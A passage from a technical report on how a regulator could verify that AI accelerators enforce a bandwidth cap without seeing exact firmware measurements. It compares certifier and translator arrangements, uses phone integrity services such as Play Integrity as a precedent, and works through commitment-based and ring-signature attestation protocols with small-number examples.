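If the operator hosts the proxy, no new party learns the measurements, because the operator already knows what its chips run. But the operator has physical access to the proxy and a strong incentive to make it report false results. A key-extraction attack such as TEE.fail would let the operator forge the proxy's attestation. An operator-run proxy would therefore need much better physical protection than current servers provide.

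A regulator that hosts the proxy could read the measurements unless secure hardware hid them from its staff. A neutral host avoids both problems, but its list of unpatched chips in many data centers would make it a valuable target for attackers. IBM designed its proxy for general-purpose computers, and no AI regulator is known to use one.

### A vendor's cloud service

Vendor cloud services already check attestation reports from AI chips, so they would be the quickest to adapt. NVIDIA's service could apply certificates from an outside certifier, remove the version strings, and sign a token stating that the cap is in force. Google and Apple already send app developers simplified verdicts about phones.

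The vendor would see every exact measurement and could link it to an individual chip. An operator that already uses NVIDIA's service would disclose nothing new to NVIDIA. A foreign government might object to sending its data centers' patch records to an American company. It might also worry that the United States could order the company to withhold or falsify verdicts. An outside certifier would not prevent such interference, because the vendor would still control the last signature.

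### CoRIM as a common format

If certifiers and translators come from different organizations, they need a common file format. The IETF's candidate is the Concise Reference Integrity Manifest (CoRIM), a compact format for telling a verifier what to expect from a device. Draft 12 of *Concise Reference Integrity Manifest* (Birkholz, Fossati and colleagues, 2026) was published on November 1 and is intended to become a Proposed Standard. It is in working group last call, the group's final round of comments before wider IETF review. Birkholz and colleagues consider it unrealistic for every relying party to evaluate complex evidence itself, which is also a reason to use translators.

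CoRIM drafts from 2025 can express a mapping from measurements to properties. They include three relevant types of record:

- A reference value tells the verifier which measurement to expect.
- An endorsed value adds a fact about the device that its own report does not contain.
- A conditional endorsement adds such a fact only if the device's measurements match certain conditions.

A property certificate would be a conditional endorsement. For build 3, it could state that a device meets version 1 of the bandwidth-cap profile if it is a specific model of accelerator, its firmware has a specific hash, and its limiter is set to 200 GB/s. The certifier would sign the file containing the certificate. The vendor could publish its reference values in a separate file signed with its own key, which suits a trust policy that relies on the certifier and the vendor for different statements.

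The drafts define flags for a few general properties, such as whether debugging is on, but none for a bandwidth cap. A standards body would have to define a bandwidth-cap claim in a CoRIM profile, a published extension of the format. Every translator would then need software that supports that profile.

NVIDIA already uses CoRIM, but in the best-documented case only for reference values. According to an IETF wiki page from April 2025, the manifest for one version of ConnectX-7 network card firmware contained one reference-value record and no conditional endorsements. At the time, this card was NVIDIA's only product with CoRIM manifests, and NVIDIA's GPUs used an older format. NVIDIA's *Concise Reference Integrity Manifest (CoRIM)* now lists the ConnectX-7, ConnectX-8, ConnectX-9 and BlueField-3, all networking products. It says that their files follow draft 06 of the specification and that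 this may change when the specification is final.

The wiki page also notes that the record in the ConnectX-7 manifest names the vendor but not the product, which would matter to an outside certifier. A reader has to infer the product from identifiers elsewhere in the file. The omission may do no harm for a firmware hash, because the hash is so specific. But a setting such as "limiter = 1" could mean "on" for one product and something else for another, so a property certificate has to name the exact model.

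CoRIM carries the certifier's mapping to the translator but does not hide anything by itself, so the translator still has to leave the measurements out of its verdict.

### Combining the choices

A regulator that wanted to start soon would probably have an independent laboratory certify the mapping and the vendor's cloud service apply it, since both already exist in some form. Rival states would have more reason to wait for certificates signed by several parties and a translator inside the chip, so that neither side had to rely on the other's companies.

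| Certifier and translator | Who sees exact measurements | What the regulator must trust | What the operator must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor certifies; its cloud service translates | vendor | the vendor, for everything | the vendor to protect fleet data |
| Laboratory certifies; vendor's cloud service translates | vendor | the laboratory's review and the vendor's verdicts | the laboratory to be prompt and the vendor to protect fleet data |
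| Laboratory certifies; operator hosts a proxy | operator | the laboratory, the proxy's code and its physical protection | the laboratory to be prompt |
| National agency certifies and hosts a proxy | agency, unless hardware prevents it | the agency | the agency to be fair and to protect fleet data |
| Several states certify; bootloader translates | the chip's bootloader | enough of the signers, the bootloader and the chip's hardware | enough of the signers to approve sound builds |
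| Outside reviewer certifies the recording code; firmware records the property | remote verifier, in the 2022 sample report | the reviewer, the recording code and the chip's hardware | the verifier to protect fleet data |

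## Phone makers' integrity verdicts as a precedent

Phones already use verdicts of this kind on a very large scale, with the vendor as both certifier and translator. A bank's app can ask Google whether it is running on a genuine Android phone, and the bank receives a short answer instead of the phone's measurements. Google decides which phones qualify and judges each phone. An AI regulator would depend on a chip vendor in the same way if the vendor certified its own firmware and ran the translator in its own cloud.

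### What Play Integrity certifies

Google's service is called Play Integrity. According to Consumer Rights Wiki's *Google Play Integrity locks out alternative operating systems* (2026), Google announced it in 2022 to replace an older service, SafetyNet, which it fully shut down in January 2025.

The app sends a request with a nonce or a hash, and its server receives a verdict on the app, the user's Google Play account and the device. For the device, Google's *Integrity verdicts* defines three main labels:

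| Label | Android 13 and later | Android 12 and earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | the root of trust for attestation comes from Google; the bootloader may be unlocked | the phone passes basic integrity checks; the bootloader may be unlocked |
| Device | hardware-backed proof that the bootloader is locked and the phone runs a certified manufacturer's image | a genuine and certified Android device |
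| Strong | the device label, plus security updates from the last year for every partition | hardware-backed proof of boot integrity, but no recent update |

A locked bootloader only starts operating systems that have an accepted signature. A phone gets every label whose conditions it meets, but developers receive only the device label by default and have to opt in to the other two.

Google's *Improved verdicts in Android 13 and later devices* explains that a certified device has passed hundreds of compatibility tests, follows Android's security model and shipped with Google's anti-malware software. The certified property therefore covers both how the phone behaves and whether its maker ships Google's products.

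### The change of May 2025

On December 3, 2024, Google announced that on Android 13 and later, the strong label would start requiring recent updates and all three labels would require hardware-backed evidence. Developers could switch to the new rules immediately, and Google moved everyone else automatically in May 2025.

Elliott (2024), in *Making the Play Integrity API faster, more resilient, and more private*, explained that Google uses hardware evidence because it makes the checks harder and more expensive to bypass, and because Google's servers then need to collect about 90% fewer device signals. Google intended the update requirement for apps with higher security needs, such as banking and government apps. Elliott also reported that apps using Play Integrity features see 80% less unauthorized use on average than other apps. That figure supports having some check, but it doesn't show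 that these criteria are the right ones.

Google estimated that the change would reduce strong verdicts by about 14.5% and device verdicts by about 0.4%. It added that the update condition might change again.

Relying parties had to adapt. Microsoft first followed Google's advice for keeping the old behavior in Intune, which companies use to manage employees' phones, and then set September 30, 2025 as the date for enforcing the new requirement, according to *Changes to Google Play strong integrity for Android 13 or above* (Bennett, 2025). The makers of the mobile game Ingress chose to check only for the basic label and the Android version, as they announced in *Updating our Google Play Integrity API settings*.

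### What the developer does not learn

If a phone receives no label, that part of the verdict is blank. The developer cannot tell whether the user has taken full administrator control of the phone, an attacker is interfering with the app, or the app is running on a computer program that imitates a phone. Other parts of the verdict can come back as "unevaluated", and the possible causes Google lists for this range from an untrustworthy device to a technical fault.

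The developer can request the Android version but doesn't receive the operating system's hash, build number or last patch date. When hardware evidence is unavailable, Google may issue a temporary verdict based on other signals. The device verdict has no field showing which kind of evidence a label is based on.

If a phone on Android 13 or later has the basic and device labels but not the strong one, at least part of its software has gone more than a year without a security update. A graded verdict thus gives the relying party a partial reason for a failure, but only by disclosing the phone's patch status.

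### App Attest and key attestation

Apple's equivalent, App Attest, has no such levels. The app creates a cryptographic key that stays in the Secure Enclave, a protected part of the device's chip, and the developer's server checks an attestation of that key once. The app then signs important requests with the key, as Apple's *Validating apps that connect to your server* describes. According to Apple's *Secure your apps with App Attest* (2026), the procedure verifies that the hardware is genuine and detects modified copies of the app.

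Developers know little about how Apple reaches its conclusion. In a thread on Apple's developer forum, *How does Apple certify the keys and queries of an application*, a developer could only guess whether Apple looks up the serial number or checks a certificate inside the Secure Enclave. Apple makes both the iPhone and its operating system, so there are no other makers of iPhone operating systems who could complain.

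Android also offers a lower-level service, key attestation, which leaves the judgment to the developer. According to Google's *Verify hardware-backed key pairs with key attestation*, the phone's protected hardware creates a key and supplies a certificate chain for it. The developer's server checks the chain up to Google's root certificate, looks for revoked certificates, and reads the attested data. According to A-SIT Plus, an Austrian software company, these data include the hash of the public key that authorized the operating system, whether the bootloader is locked, and the patch level. Play Integrity uses the same evidence, but the developer sees only Google's conclusion.

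The hash of the signing key is a compromise between an exact measurement and a property. It identifies who signed the operating system but not which build is running, so a developer who accepts it doesn't have to update a list of accepted builds after each patch. A chip vendor that signed capped builds with a separate key could spare a regulator the same work. The regulator would still need someone to confirm that the vendor uses that key only for capped builds.

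Like measured boot, Play Integrity and App Attest check software when it loads but not while it runs, as *Extending Layered Attestation into ARM Application Run-Times* (2026) points out.

### Secure phones that fail

The longest-running dispute involves GrapheneOS, a privacy-focused operating system built on Android's open-source code. It passes the basic check but not the device check, because Google has not certified it.

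In July 2024, the login-security app Authy began enforcing Play Integrity and stopped working on GrapheneOS. Shawn Willden, who works on Android's hardware security at Google, defended the result: "If it's not an official OS, we have to assume it's bad." His reason was that Play Integrity cannot detect whether a custom system has subverted Android's security model (*Loss of popular 2FA tool puts security-minded GrapheneOS in a paradox*, 2024). Android Authority's *Sorry, custom ROM fans* (2024) reports that Willden's team and some managers liked the idea of certifying other systems, but that too few people used them to justify the work.

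More apps have since shut these users out:

- In July 2026, Volkswagen drivers with GrapheneOS and similar systems could no longer check their car's range or control its charging from their phones. Holwerda (2026), in *Volkswagen blocks custom Android ROM users from VW application*, quotes a report that the company was looking into the problem but expected no early solution.
- In August, GrapheneOS accused the financial company Revolut of blocking its users while still supporting Android 9, which dates from 2018, as reported by Horne (2026), in *GrapheneOS isn't pulling any punches in its beef with Revolut*.
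- From mid-October, customers of the Dutch bank ASN reported that Wero, a European payment service, worked only intermittently or not at all on such phones.

On the last weekend of November, GrapheneOS complained about Google Wallet, saying that Google's check admits phones that have gone more than a decade without patches. Keverenge (2026), in *GrapheneOS calls out Google over the shortage of Google Wallet alternatives*, confirmed that even the strong label requires no recent patch on Android 12 or older. The device label has no patch deadline on any version. Google's definitions therefore support the complaint that badly outdated phones can pass. GrapheneOS also claims to be far more secure than anything Google certifies, but that is its own assessment.

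As an alternative to integrity verdicts, GrapheneOS's *Attestation compatibility guide* recommends that apps use key attestation and accept the signing keys that the project publishes in a signed list. The European Payments Initiative (EPI), which runs Wero, rejected this approach in a letter that a user posted. According to the anoni.net community's *Wero payments and Play Integrity checks in the Dutch ASN Bank app* (2026), EPI wrote that key attestation proves where a key is stored but cannot verify the app or the operating system.

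EPI seems to be wrong about the operating system, at least about its state at startup. Google describes key attestation as a strong signal of boot integrity and uses it for Play Integrity. But EPI would still have to judge each additional system and keep its list up to date, and few of its customers would benefit.

### The discrimination that properties were meant to prevent

Sadeghi and Stüble predicted that content providers would approve only mainstream systems, and they proposed property-based attestation to prevent this. Google's Play Integrity reports something close to a property, but apps that rely on it still exclude some users of other systems.

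The cause is both which property is attested and who certifies it. "A locked bootloader and security updates from the last year" describes the phone, and several makers' systems could satisfy it, whereas "a certified manufacturer's image" is in effect a list of approved products. Sadeghi and Stüble also let the remote party choose a certifier it trusts, while a developer who uses Play Integrity can use only Google.

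More detail about a phone's configuration would let a bank admit GrapheneOS, although Sadeghi and Stüble expected such detail to enable discrimination. Their prediction still holds in one respect, because most banks don't use that detail. Hiding the configuration prevents discrimination only if the attested property is neutral between products and a newcomer can find someone to certify that its product has the property.

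### Complaints to regulators and a rival scheme

GrapheneOS threatened Google with legal action in 2024, Android Authority reported. In November 2026, it also accused Google of pressuring phone makers not to work with GrapheneOS and said it wanted to talk to the US Department of Justice (Rudra, 2026, *GrapheneOS Accuses Google of Kneecapping Android Partners With Pixel Exclusives*).

GrapheneOS and some of its users have complained to the European Commission under the Digital Markets Act, which sets competition rules for the largest technology platforms. One user posted the Commission's reply in the GrapheneOS forum thread *I complained to the European Comission Digital Markets Act Team*. The Commission's team said it would take the information into account but promised no action. In March 2026, GrapheneOS wrote that it had raised Play Integrity with the Commission several times and that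 "nothing was achieved so far".

On July 16, the European Commission (2026) ordered Google to open parts of Android to competitors. The order covers 11 features relevant to AI services, so it probably won't help alternative operating systems pass integrity checks.

Some smaller companies have started Unified Attestation, which became public in early 2026 and aims to be a free, open-source alternative to Play Integrity. Its backers are the phone maker Volla and the companies behind the Android-based systems /e/OS and iodéOS. GrapheneOS called it no better than Google's service and asked developers to boycott it, according to PiunikaWeb's *GrapheneOS calls on privacy focused app developers to boycott European Unified Attestation* (2026). A shared certifier can evidently still draw objections if some of its members compete with the products it would judge.

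### How the vendors responded to leaked keys

Attestation keys leaked from phones have let attackers get passing verdicts for devices that should have failed. Google keeps a public list of revoked keys and usually adds a leaked key within several days. Google may take longer if the affected phones can receive new keys securely or if revocation would affect very many phones.

Google is also phasing out the keys that manufacturers install at the factory. Phones that launch with Android 16 can only receive their attestation keys remotely, and Google can revoke these keys one phone at a time. In February 2026, it began issuing certificates to remotely provisioned phones under a new root, but older phones with factory keys stay on the old root.

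Apple gives developers an approximate count of the keys that one device has attested for an app, which they can use to look for abuse, according to *Assessing fraud risk*. A high count may mean that a compromised device is producing attestations for many modified copies of the app.

### Testing the lessons for chips

Google changed the meaning of the "strong" label without renaming it or needing any developer's consent. It gave five months' notice, and developers could restore the old definition with a few lines of code that required the strong label on older phones and the device label on newer ones. This worked only because Google still offered the parts of the old definition separately. Google also adjusts verdicts when it detects leaked keys or excessive activity, "without requiring any developer work".

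A chip regulator would want the first kind of change to require its approval and the second kind to happen quickly. Numbered property profiles would help, because a stricter condition would need a new number.

Suppose the vendor in the running example quietly added "SVN of at least 3" to its bandwidth-cap verdict. All four builds in the fleet have the cap, but only the 200 chips on build 4 would pass. The regulator would see 800 failures and could not tell whether the operator had removed the cap or was late with its updates. Separate labels for the cap and for current firmware would make the reason clear, but would also disclose that 800 chips run older firmware. NVIDIA's measres claim already has a mild form of this problem.

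Appeals are weak because responsibility is divided. Google says Play Integrity doesn't block anyone because developers decide how to use its verdicts. ASN's customers received nearly identical replies about Wero's security requirements, and EPI relied on Google's verdict. A phone owner can try to repair a faulty certification with a button in the Play Store, but the maker of an uncertified system has no equivalent.

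Large customers fare better. After the May 2025 change, some companies' device-management apps risked losing their verdicts because Google no longer recognized how employees' phones had installed them. Android Enterprise, Google's program for business customers, then announced that Google had changed its policy to accommodate verified management apps. This suggests that a vendor will correct its criteria for customers it wants to keep, but a small operator or a foreign regulator can't count on the same treatment.

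### Where the analogy fails

Few companies make advanced AI chips, and their chips generally run only firmware that the maker has signed. No independent project could therefore offer an equivalent of GrapheneOS for NVIDIA's GPUs that a vendor's verdicts might exclude. The verdicts would be more likely to exclude owners of older chips that no longer receive updates and small chip makers whose firmware no certifier has examined. A regulator would also have less choice than a bank, because reading the underlying evidence would defeat the purpose of the scheme.

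Operators of large data centers have engineers who can test an update before installing it and lawyers who can negotiate notice periods, so they would be less likely than phone users to be excluded by accident. But an error would do them more harm. An operator might have to halt a training run on hundreds of chips, while a driver whose app fails can still drive the car.

Operators are also more capable opponents than most people who tamper with phones. Apple's count works because an app has many users and its developer can tolerate some fraud. A regulator may not be able to tolerate a single cluster of a few hundred uncapped chips, and such a cluster might not stand out in any statistics.

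With AI chips, the relying party would be a state, which, unlike a bank that relies on Google's verdicts, could write notice periods, reasons and appeals into law. But governments that rely on phone verdicts have so far mostly accepted the vendors' terms. In February 2025, users asked the developers of the European Union's Digital Identity Wallet to remove its Play Integrity requirement. Consumer Rights Wiki reports that the requirement had shut some of them out of their digital government documents. The plans for the EU's age-verification app listed both Play Integrity and App Attest, which prompted an objection titled *Do not add Google Play Integrity integration*.

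Google and Apple both advise developers not to treat a failed check as final. Google recommends a fallback for users without the strong label, and Apple recommends assessing the risk before blocking anyone. An AI regulator's fallback would probably be an inspection, which is slow and exposes much of what the verdict was meant to keep private.

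## Proving a property without revealing the measurement

Two protocols from 2006 and 2008 use cryptography to keep a chip's measurements private, instead of relying on a translator. The chip's security module (a TPM in both papers) hides the measurement inside a signed number, and the operator's host computer proves to the regulator that the hidden measurement is acceptable. The regulator checks the proof directly, without seeing the measurement.

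Neither paper reports an implementation, and nobody is known to run either protocol on AI chips. Some newer work uses the name "property attestation" for something weaker. In the version that *PAL*M* describes, the verifier receives the measurement itself and looks it up among an authority's reference values.

### Hiding a configuration in a commitment

A commitment is a value that fixes a secret without revealing it and can later be opened to show what the secret was. A plain hash of the configuration would not work, because the regulator could hash the configuration of every known build and see which one matched. Both protocols use a commitment devised by the cryptographer Torben Pedersen, which mixes in a random number:

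C = g^cs · h^r mod P

- cs is the chip's configuration, written as a number.
- r is a random number that the module picks afresh for each report.
- P is a large prime number, and "mod P" means keeping only the remainder after division by P.
- g and h are public numbers. The powers of each run through the same Q values mod P and then repeat, where Q is another large prime.

The running example uses the small numbers P = 23, Q = 11, g = 2 and h = 3. Builds 1 to 4 have configurations 2, 4, 6 and 9. Build 1 has the flaw that lets a user lift the bandwidth cap, so only 4, 6 and 9 are acceptable. A chip on build 2 has cs = 4. If its module picks r = 7, then 2^4 = 16 and 3^7 = 2,187, which leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 23. Multiplying 16 by 2 gives 32, which leaves a remainder of 9, so C = 9.

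The regulator cannot work backwards from 9 to build 2, because build 3 with r = 4 also gives 9, and so does build 4 with r = 5. Every possible build has exactly one r that produces this commitment, so even unlimited computing power would not reveal which build was committed.

The operator must not be able to find a second way to open the commitment. Doing so would require the discrete logarithm of h, which is the power of g that equals h. The numbers in the example are too small to be secure, because anyone can find this power by trial. It is 8, since 2^8 = 256 leaves a remainder of 3. The 2008 paper suggests a P of 1,024 bits and a Q of 160 bits. Today's designs would use a larger P, or an elliptic curve, where the same formulas work with shorter numbers.

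The operator therefore must not choose g and h, because it could pick a pair whose discrete logarithm it knew. The regulator could choose them, but the operator should check them first. If the regulator set h to 1, the random part would vanish, and C would be the same for every chip on build 2.

### The 2006 protocol: proving possession of a certificate

In the 2006 protocol, Chen and colleagues keep the certifier. It signs pairs of a configuration, cs, and a property, ps, with a type of signature invented by Jan Camenisch and Anna Lysyanskaya. The signature consists of three numbers, A, e and v, that satisfy this equation:

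Z = A^e · R0^cs · R1^ps · S^v mod n

Here n is the product of two secret primes, and R0, R1, S and Z are public numbers that the certifier generates along with n. To sign, the certifier picks a random prime e and a random number v, then solves for A. Solving for A requires taking an e-th root mod n, which is practical only for someone who knows the two primes.

One attestation works as follows:

1. The regulator sends a nonce.
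2. The module picks r and computes C = g^cs · h^r mod P from the configuration in its registers. It signs C together with the regulator's nonce and one of its own.
3. The module gives C, r and the signature to the host.
4. The host disguises the certificate. It picks a random number w and replaces A with A' = A · S^w, and v with v' = v − w·e. The changes cancel out, so the equation still holds.
5. The host proves in zero knowledge that it knows values of cs, e, v' and r that satisfy both the certificate equation and the commitment equation.
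6. The regulator checks the module's signature and the host's proof.

The module has to create the commitment because the operator controls the host. If the host could choose the committed value, the operator could run a chip on build 1 and commit to the configuration of build 3. The disguise in step 4 prevents the regulator from recognizing a published certificate or noticing that two reports used the same one.

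The proof in step 5 has to show that the same cs appears in both equations. The host first picks a random mask for each secret and evaluates both equations with the masks in place of the secrets. It hashes the results with the nonces to get a number c, called the challenge. For each secret it then sends this reply:

reply = mask + c · secret

The regulator uses the replies to recompute the masked results and checks that they hash to c. The masks keep the secrets hidden. The host sends only one reply for cs, and the regulator uses it in both equations, so the committed configuration must be the certified one.

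Powers of g repeat every Q steps, so different configurations can give the same commitment. In the small example, 4 and 15 do, so a certificate for configuration 15 would seem to fit a chip in configuration 4. The host therefore also proves that cs is short enough to rule out such matches.

With the suggested parameters, a certificate is about 620 bytes and a full report about 1.3 kilobytes, if the module signs with 2,048-bit RSA. Neither size depends on how many builds the certifier has approved.

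The security theorem covers two goals. Unforgeability means that nobody can produce a valid report without a genuine module in the right configuration, and unlinkability means that the verifier cannot deduce the configuration from the report. Chen and colleagues prove both by comparing the protocol with an ideal one in which an incorruptible party does all the checking. The proof rests on three assumptions:

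- Discrete logarithms are hard to compute.
- The strong RSA assumption holds. Given n and a random number Z, nobody can find any A and any e greater than 1 for which A^e = Z mod n.
- The hash function behaves like a perfectly random function, which cryptographers call the random oracle model.

### Proving that a configuration is not on a rejected list

When the certifier withdraws the certificate for build 1, the regulator cannot search the reports for it, because each report disguises its certificate. Chen and colleagues therefore add a second proof, in which the host shows that its hidden configuration is not on a list of rejected configurations. The certifier can supply the list, or the regulator and operator can negotiate it.

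For each rejected configuration cs_j, both sides compute G_j = C / g^cs_j mod P. Dividing by a number mod P means multiplying by its inverse, the number that gives 1 when multiplied with it. The host then picks a random β and sends:

D_j = h^(r·β) / G_j^β mod P

If the chip's configuration is cs_j, the powers of g in G_j cancel and leave h^r. The top and bottom of the fraction are then equal, so D_j is 1 and the regulator rejects the chip. Otherwise, D_j is not 1. The host also sends F = f^r, where f is a third public number like g and h, and proves that it used the same r and β throughout.

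Suppose the rejected list contains only build 1, with configuration 2, and the host picks β = 5:

| Chip | C | G | D | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| build 2 (cs = 4, r = 7) | 9 | 8 | 2 | accepted |
| build 1 (cs = 2, r = 7) | 8 | 2 | 1 | rejected |

As printed in the 2006 paper, this proof has a privacy flaw that appears once the list has two entries. The host uses the same β for the whole list, and each D_j equals g^(β·(cs_j − cs)). Suppose the list also contains build 5, with configuration 5. The chip on build 2 then sends D values of 2 and 9. The regulator divides the second by the first and gets 16, which equals g^(3β) because the two rejected configurations differ by 3. Raising 16 to the fourth power gives g^β = 9, because 3 × 4 = 12, which is 1 more than Q. The regulator can now calculate that the first D value would be 2 for build 2, 4 for build 3 and 6 for build 4. Since the chip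 sent 2, the regulator learns that it runs build 2.

This calculation doesn't require a discrete logarithm, so it works equally well with full-size numbers. The host can fix the problem by picking a new β for every entry, which makes the proof somewhat longer.

### The 2008 protocol: proving membership of a list

The 2008 protocol replaces the certifier with a list of acceptable configurations that the regulator and the operator agree on. To prove that a chip's configuration is on the list, Chen and colleagues use a ring signature, which shows that someone signed a message with one of several private keys but doesn't reveal which one. Unlike a group signature, a ring signature needs no manager to set up the group.

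With the list {4, 6, 9} and the chip on build 2, the protocol runs as follows:

1. The regulator sends a nonce.
2. The module picks r = 7, computes C = 9 and signs C together with the nonce. It gives C, r and the signature to the host.
3. For each configuration on the list, the host computes y_j = C / g^cs_j mod P. The results are 2, 12 and 13.
4. The host makes a ring signature on the nonce, with 2, 12 and 13 as the public keys and r as its private key.
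5. The regulator computes the same three public keys from C and the list, then checks the module's signature and the ring signature.

This works because dividing C by the right power of g leaves only h^r. The first key is 3^7 mod 23 = 2, so r = 7 is its private key. The host doesn't have a private key for 12 or 13.

The ring signature comes from work by Abe, Ohkubo and Suzuki in 2002, which extended an ordinary signature scheme by Claus Schnorr. The host makes it in five steps:

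1. It picks a random α = 6, and random challenges for the two keys it cannot use, c2 = 3 and c3 = 5.
2. It computes z = h^α · y2^c2 · y3^c3 mod P. The three factors are 16, 3 and 4, so z = 192 mod 23 = 8.
3. It hashes z with the nonce, the public keys and the other public numbers. Assume that the hash value is 10.
4. It computes the remaining challenge so that all three add up to the hash value: c1 = 10 − 3 − 5 = 2.
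5. It computes s = α − c1 · r mod Q = 6 − 14 = −8, which is 3 mod 11.

The signature is s = 3 with the challenges 2, 3 and 5. To check it, the regulator computes h^s · y1^c1 · y2^c2 · y3^c3 mod P. The factors are 4, 4, 3 and 4, and their product is again 192, which is 8 mod P. The regulator hashes 8 with the same public data, gets 10, and confirms that the challenges 2, 3 and 5 also add up to 10.

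The host could choose two of the three challenges freely, but the hash fixed the total of all three only after the host had settled on z. The host therefore could not control the last challenge and needed a private key to answer it. All three keys play the same role in the finished signature, so the regulator cannot tell which challenge came last.

Now suppose a chip on build 1, with configuration 2, tries to pass. If r = 7, then C = 8 and the public keys are 12, 3 and 9. The module's r is not the private key for any of them. But the second key is 3, which is h^1, so the host can see that the private key is 1 and pass as build 3. With full-size numbers, it could not find this key. If it did, it could also compute the discrete logarithm of h:

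(cs − cs_j) / (r' − r) mod Q = (2 − 6) / (1 − 7) mod 11 = 8

Here r' is the private key that the host found, and 2^8 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 23. Cheating this way is therefore at least as hard as computing a discrete logarithm, and showing this is the central step in the security proof.

### What the 2008 theorems promise

The first theorem limits the chance that a chip whose configuration is not on the list can pass:

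chance of cheating ≤ q² / 2^160 + ε(module) + ε(ring) + ε(log)

The first term is the chance that the regulator repeats a nonce, where q is the number of times the protocol runs and 160 is the suggested nonce length in bits. The other three terms are the chances of forging the module's signature, forging the ring signature, and computing the discrete logarithm. If 1,000 chips reported every hour for ten years, q would be about 88 million and the first term about 5 × 10^-33. The ring signature again needs the random oracle model.

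The theorem assumes that nobody can break into the module. An operator who extracted its signing key could sign a commitment to build 3's configuration no matter what the chip was running. Chen and colleagues rely on revoking module keys to handle that case.

The second theorem is that the messages do not reveal which listed configuration the chip has, even to an attacker with unlimited computing power. The theorem assumes an honest host, because the host knows the configuration and could always disclose it. This assumption suits AI governance, where the host usually belongs to the operator whose information the protocol protects.

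### Costs and the missing command

The module does little more work than in ordinary attestation. Regardless of the list's length, it picks r, computes C, and signs C instead of the measurement. However, Chu and Yu (2012) called the computations in existing property-based protocols rather complex, especially for the TPM.

In the 2008 protocol, the work for the host and the regulator grows linearly with the length of the list, as does the ring signature, which contains one number per entry plus one more. Each number takes 20 bytes, so the signature for a list of three builds takes 80 bytes. The signature for the 15,360 combinations of patches, compiler settings and versions in the earlier example would take about 307 kilobytes. In the 2006 protocol, only the revocation proof grows, by about 204 bytes for each rejected configuration. For an accelerator with six builds, the growth would not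 matter in either protocol.

The harder practical problem was that TPMs had no command to create and sign a commitment to a configuration stored inside them. Chen and colleagues noted this in 2008 and said a firmware change would be enough to add one. The 2006 protocol needs the same operation, although it was meant to work with existing hardware. A GPU like the H100, which signs its 64 measurement records openly, would need a similar addition. The vendor would also have to combine the relevant records into a single value for cs.

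If a vendor is adding a command anyway, it could use a simpler design described by Chen and colleagues. The module receives the list and the nonce, compares its configuration with each entry, and signs the result ("1" or "0") together with the list and nonce. They rejected this design because a TPM has so little memory that long lists would have to arrive in pieces. But the list for an AI chip would be short. Any modern security processor could handle ten 48-byte hashes, which take up 480 bytes. For a single accelerator model, the simple comparison gives the regulator the same answer as the ring signature, and much less can go wrong.

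### Keys that work only in an approved configuration

Some schemes work around the missing command by controlling when a chip can use a signing key. Sadeghi and Stüble outlined one in 2004, based on group signatures. Each member of a group has a private key, and anyone can check a signature with the group's single public key without learning which member signed.

In this version, the group represents a property and the group's members are configurations. For the bandwidth cap, the certifier would create one public key and give builds 2, 3 and 4 a private key each. It would seal each private key to its build, so that the TPM releases the key only when the chip runs that build. The chip would then sign the regulator's nonce, and the regulator would check the signature with the public key for "bandwidth cap". Some group signature schemes would also let the certifier add new builds to the group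 and exclude flawed ones.

The certifier has more power here than in the 2006 protocol because it creates the private keys and could use them to forge a report. Group signatures also let a designated party find out which member signed, which could be useful in a dispute but weakens the secrecy. Sealing protects a key only until the TPM releases it. If a flaw in build 2 let the operator copy the released key, a chip running any other build could use it.

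Debes, Giannetsos and Krontiris (2021), in *BLINDTRUST*, built a close relative with existing TPM 2.0 commands. They designed it for networks of software containers, where a central orchestrator starts and manages every machine:

1. The orchestrator has each machine's TPM create a signing key that works only in states the orchestrator has approved.
2. It checks the new key, certifies it and announces it to the other machines.
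3. It signs a description of the machine's currently acceptable state.
4. The machine measures its actual configuration into the TPM.
5. Another machine sends a nonce. The TPM signs it only if the measurements match the approved state.

In the protocol by Debes and colleagues, the orchestrator signs a new description after every configuration change, and the other machines keep using the public key they already have. An earlier scheme needed a new key after each change. Debes and colleagues implemented their protocol with a TPM. They argue that ordinary property-based attestation is burdensome because everyone must agree on reference values or on what counts as having a property. Their scheme leaves that decision to the orchestrator, which knows the configuration of every machine. In AI governance, both the regulator and the operator would need to trust the orchestrator.

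| Scheme | Who approves builds | What the chip needs | What grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group signature (2004) | certifier | sealing | the number of private keys, with the approved builds |
| Hidden certificate (2006) | certifier | a signed commitment | the revocation proof, with the rejected builds |
| Ring signature (2008) | regulator and operator | a signed commitment | the proof, with the approved builds |
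| Locked key (2021) | orchestrator | TPM 2.0 key policies | the number of approvals, with the machines and their updates |

### What the regulator can still work out

A regulator that knows there are only three acceptable builds can guess which one is running, however good the cryptography is. If the list of acceptable builds had only one entry, a successful proof would reveal the build. Chen and colleagues advise the prover to run the protocol only with lists of an acceptable size. An AI operator could not easily follow that advice, because the vendor may have released only a few acceptable builds. Adding builds that nobody uses would make the list longer without making the guess much harder.

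Operators also don't use all builds equally. Of the 900 chips with an acceptable build in the example, 300 run build 2, 400 run build 3 and 200 run build 4. A regulator that always guessed build 3 would be right for 44% of them, compared with 33% if the builds were equally common. The 2008 paper's formal definition of privacy compares the attacker's success with a random guess from the list, so it doesn't account for this kind of background knowledge. The proof adds nothing to what the regulator already knows, but a regulator that knew the release dates and the operator's usual patching schedule could guess much better.

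Repeated queries are more damaging. Suppose the regulator first asks each chip to prove that its configuration is in {4, 6}, and later asks about {6, 9}:

| Build | First list {4, 6} | Second list {6, 9} |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | pass | fail |
| 3 | pass | pass |
| 4 | fail | pass |

The two answers together identify the build of every chip. The regulator can match them up as long as each report identifies its chip.

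Hiding the chips' identities would not fully solve this. TPMs already support direct anonymous attestation, which proves that a genuine TPM signed a report without revealing which TPM it was. But the regulator would still see that 700 of the 900 chips passed the first query and 600 passed the second. It could conclude that 200 run build 4, 300 run build 2, and the remaining 400 run build 3.

Chen and colleagues suggest that the prover adopt a privacy policy against such abuse. For AI chips, the simplest policy would be to answer only for the complete list in the published property profile. The policy would also have to cover rejected lists in the 2006 protocol, since a chip that proves it is on neither build 2 nor build 4 must be on build 3. And it would have to cover all regulators together, because two allied states could each use its own reasonable list and then compare results.

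Even a good-faith change to the list works like a second query. If the regulator removes build 2 because of a new flaw and 300 chips immediately fail attestation, it learns that they were running build 2.

### What "without a trusted third party" means

The title of the 2008 paper describes attestation without a trusted third party. The protocol runs without a certifier, so no outsider can delay a report by withholding a certificate, but it starts from a list of configurations that both sides already trust. The ring signature proves that a chip's configuration is 4, 6 or 9. It does not show whether those configurations enforce the bandwidth cap.

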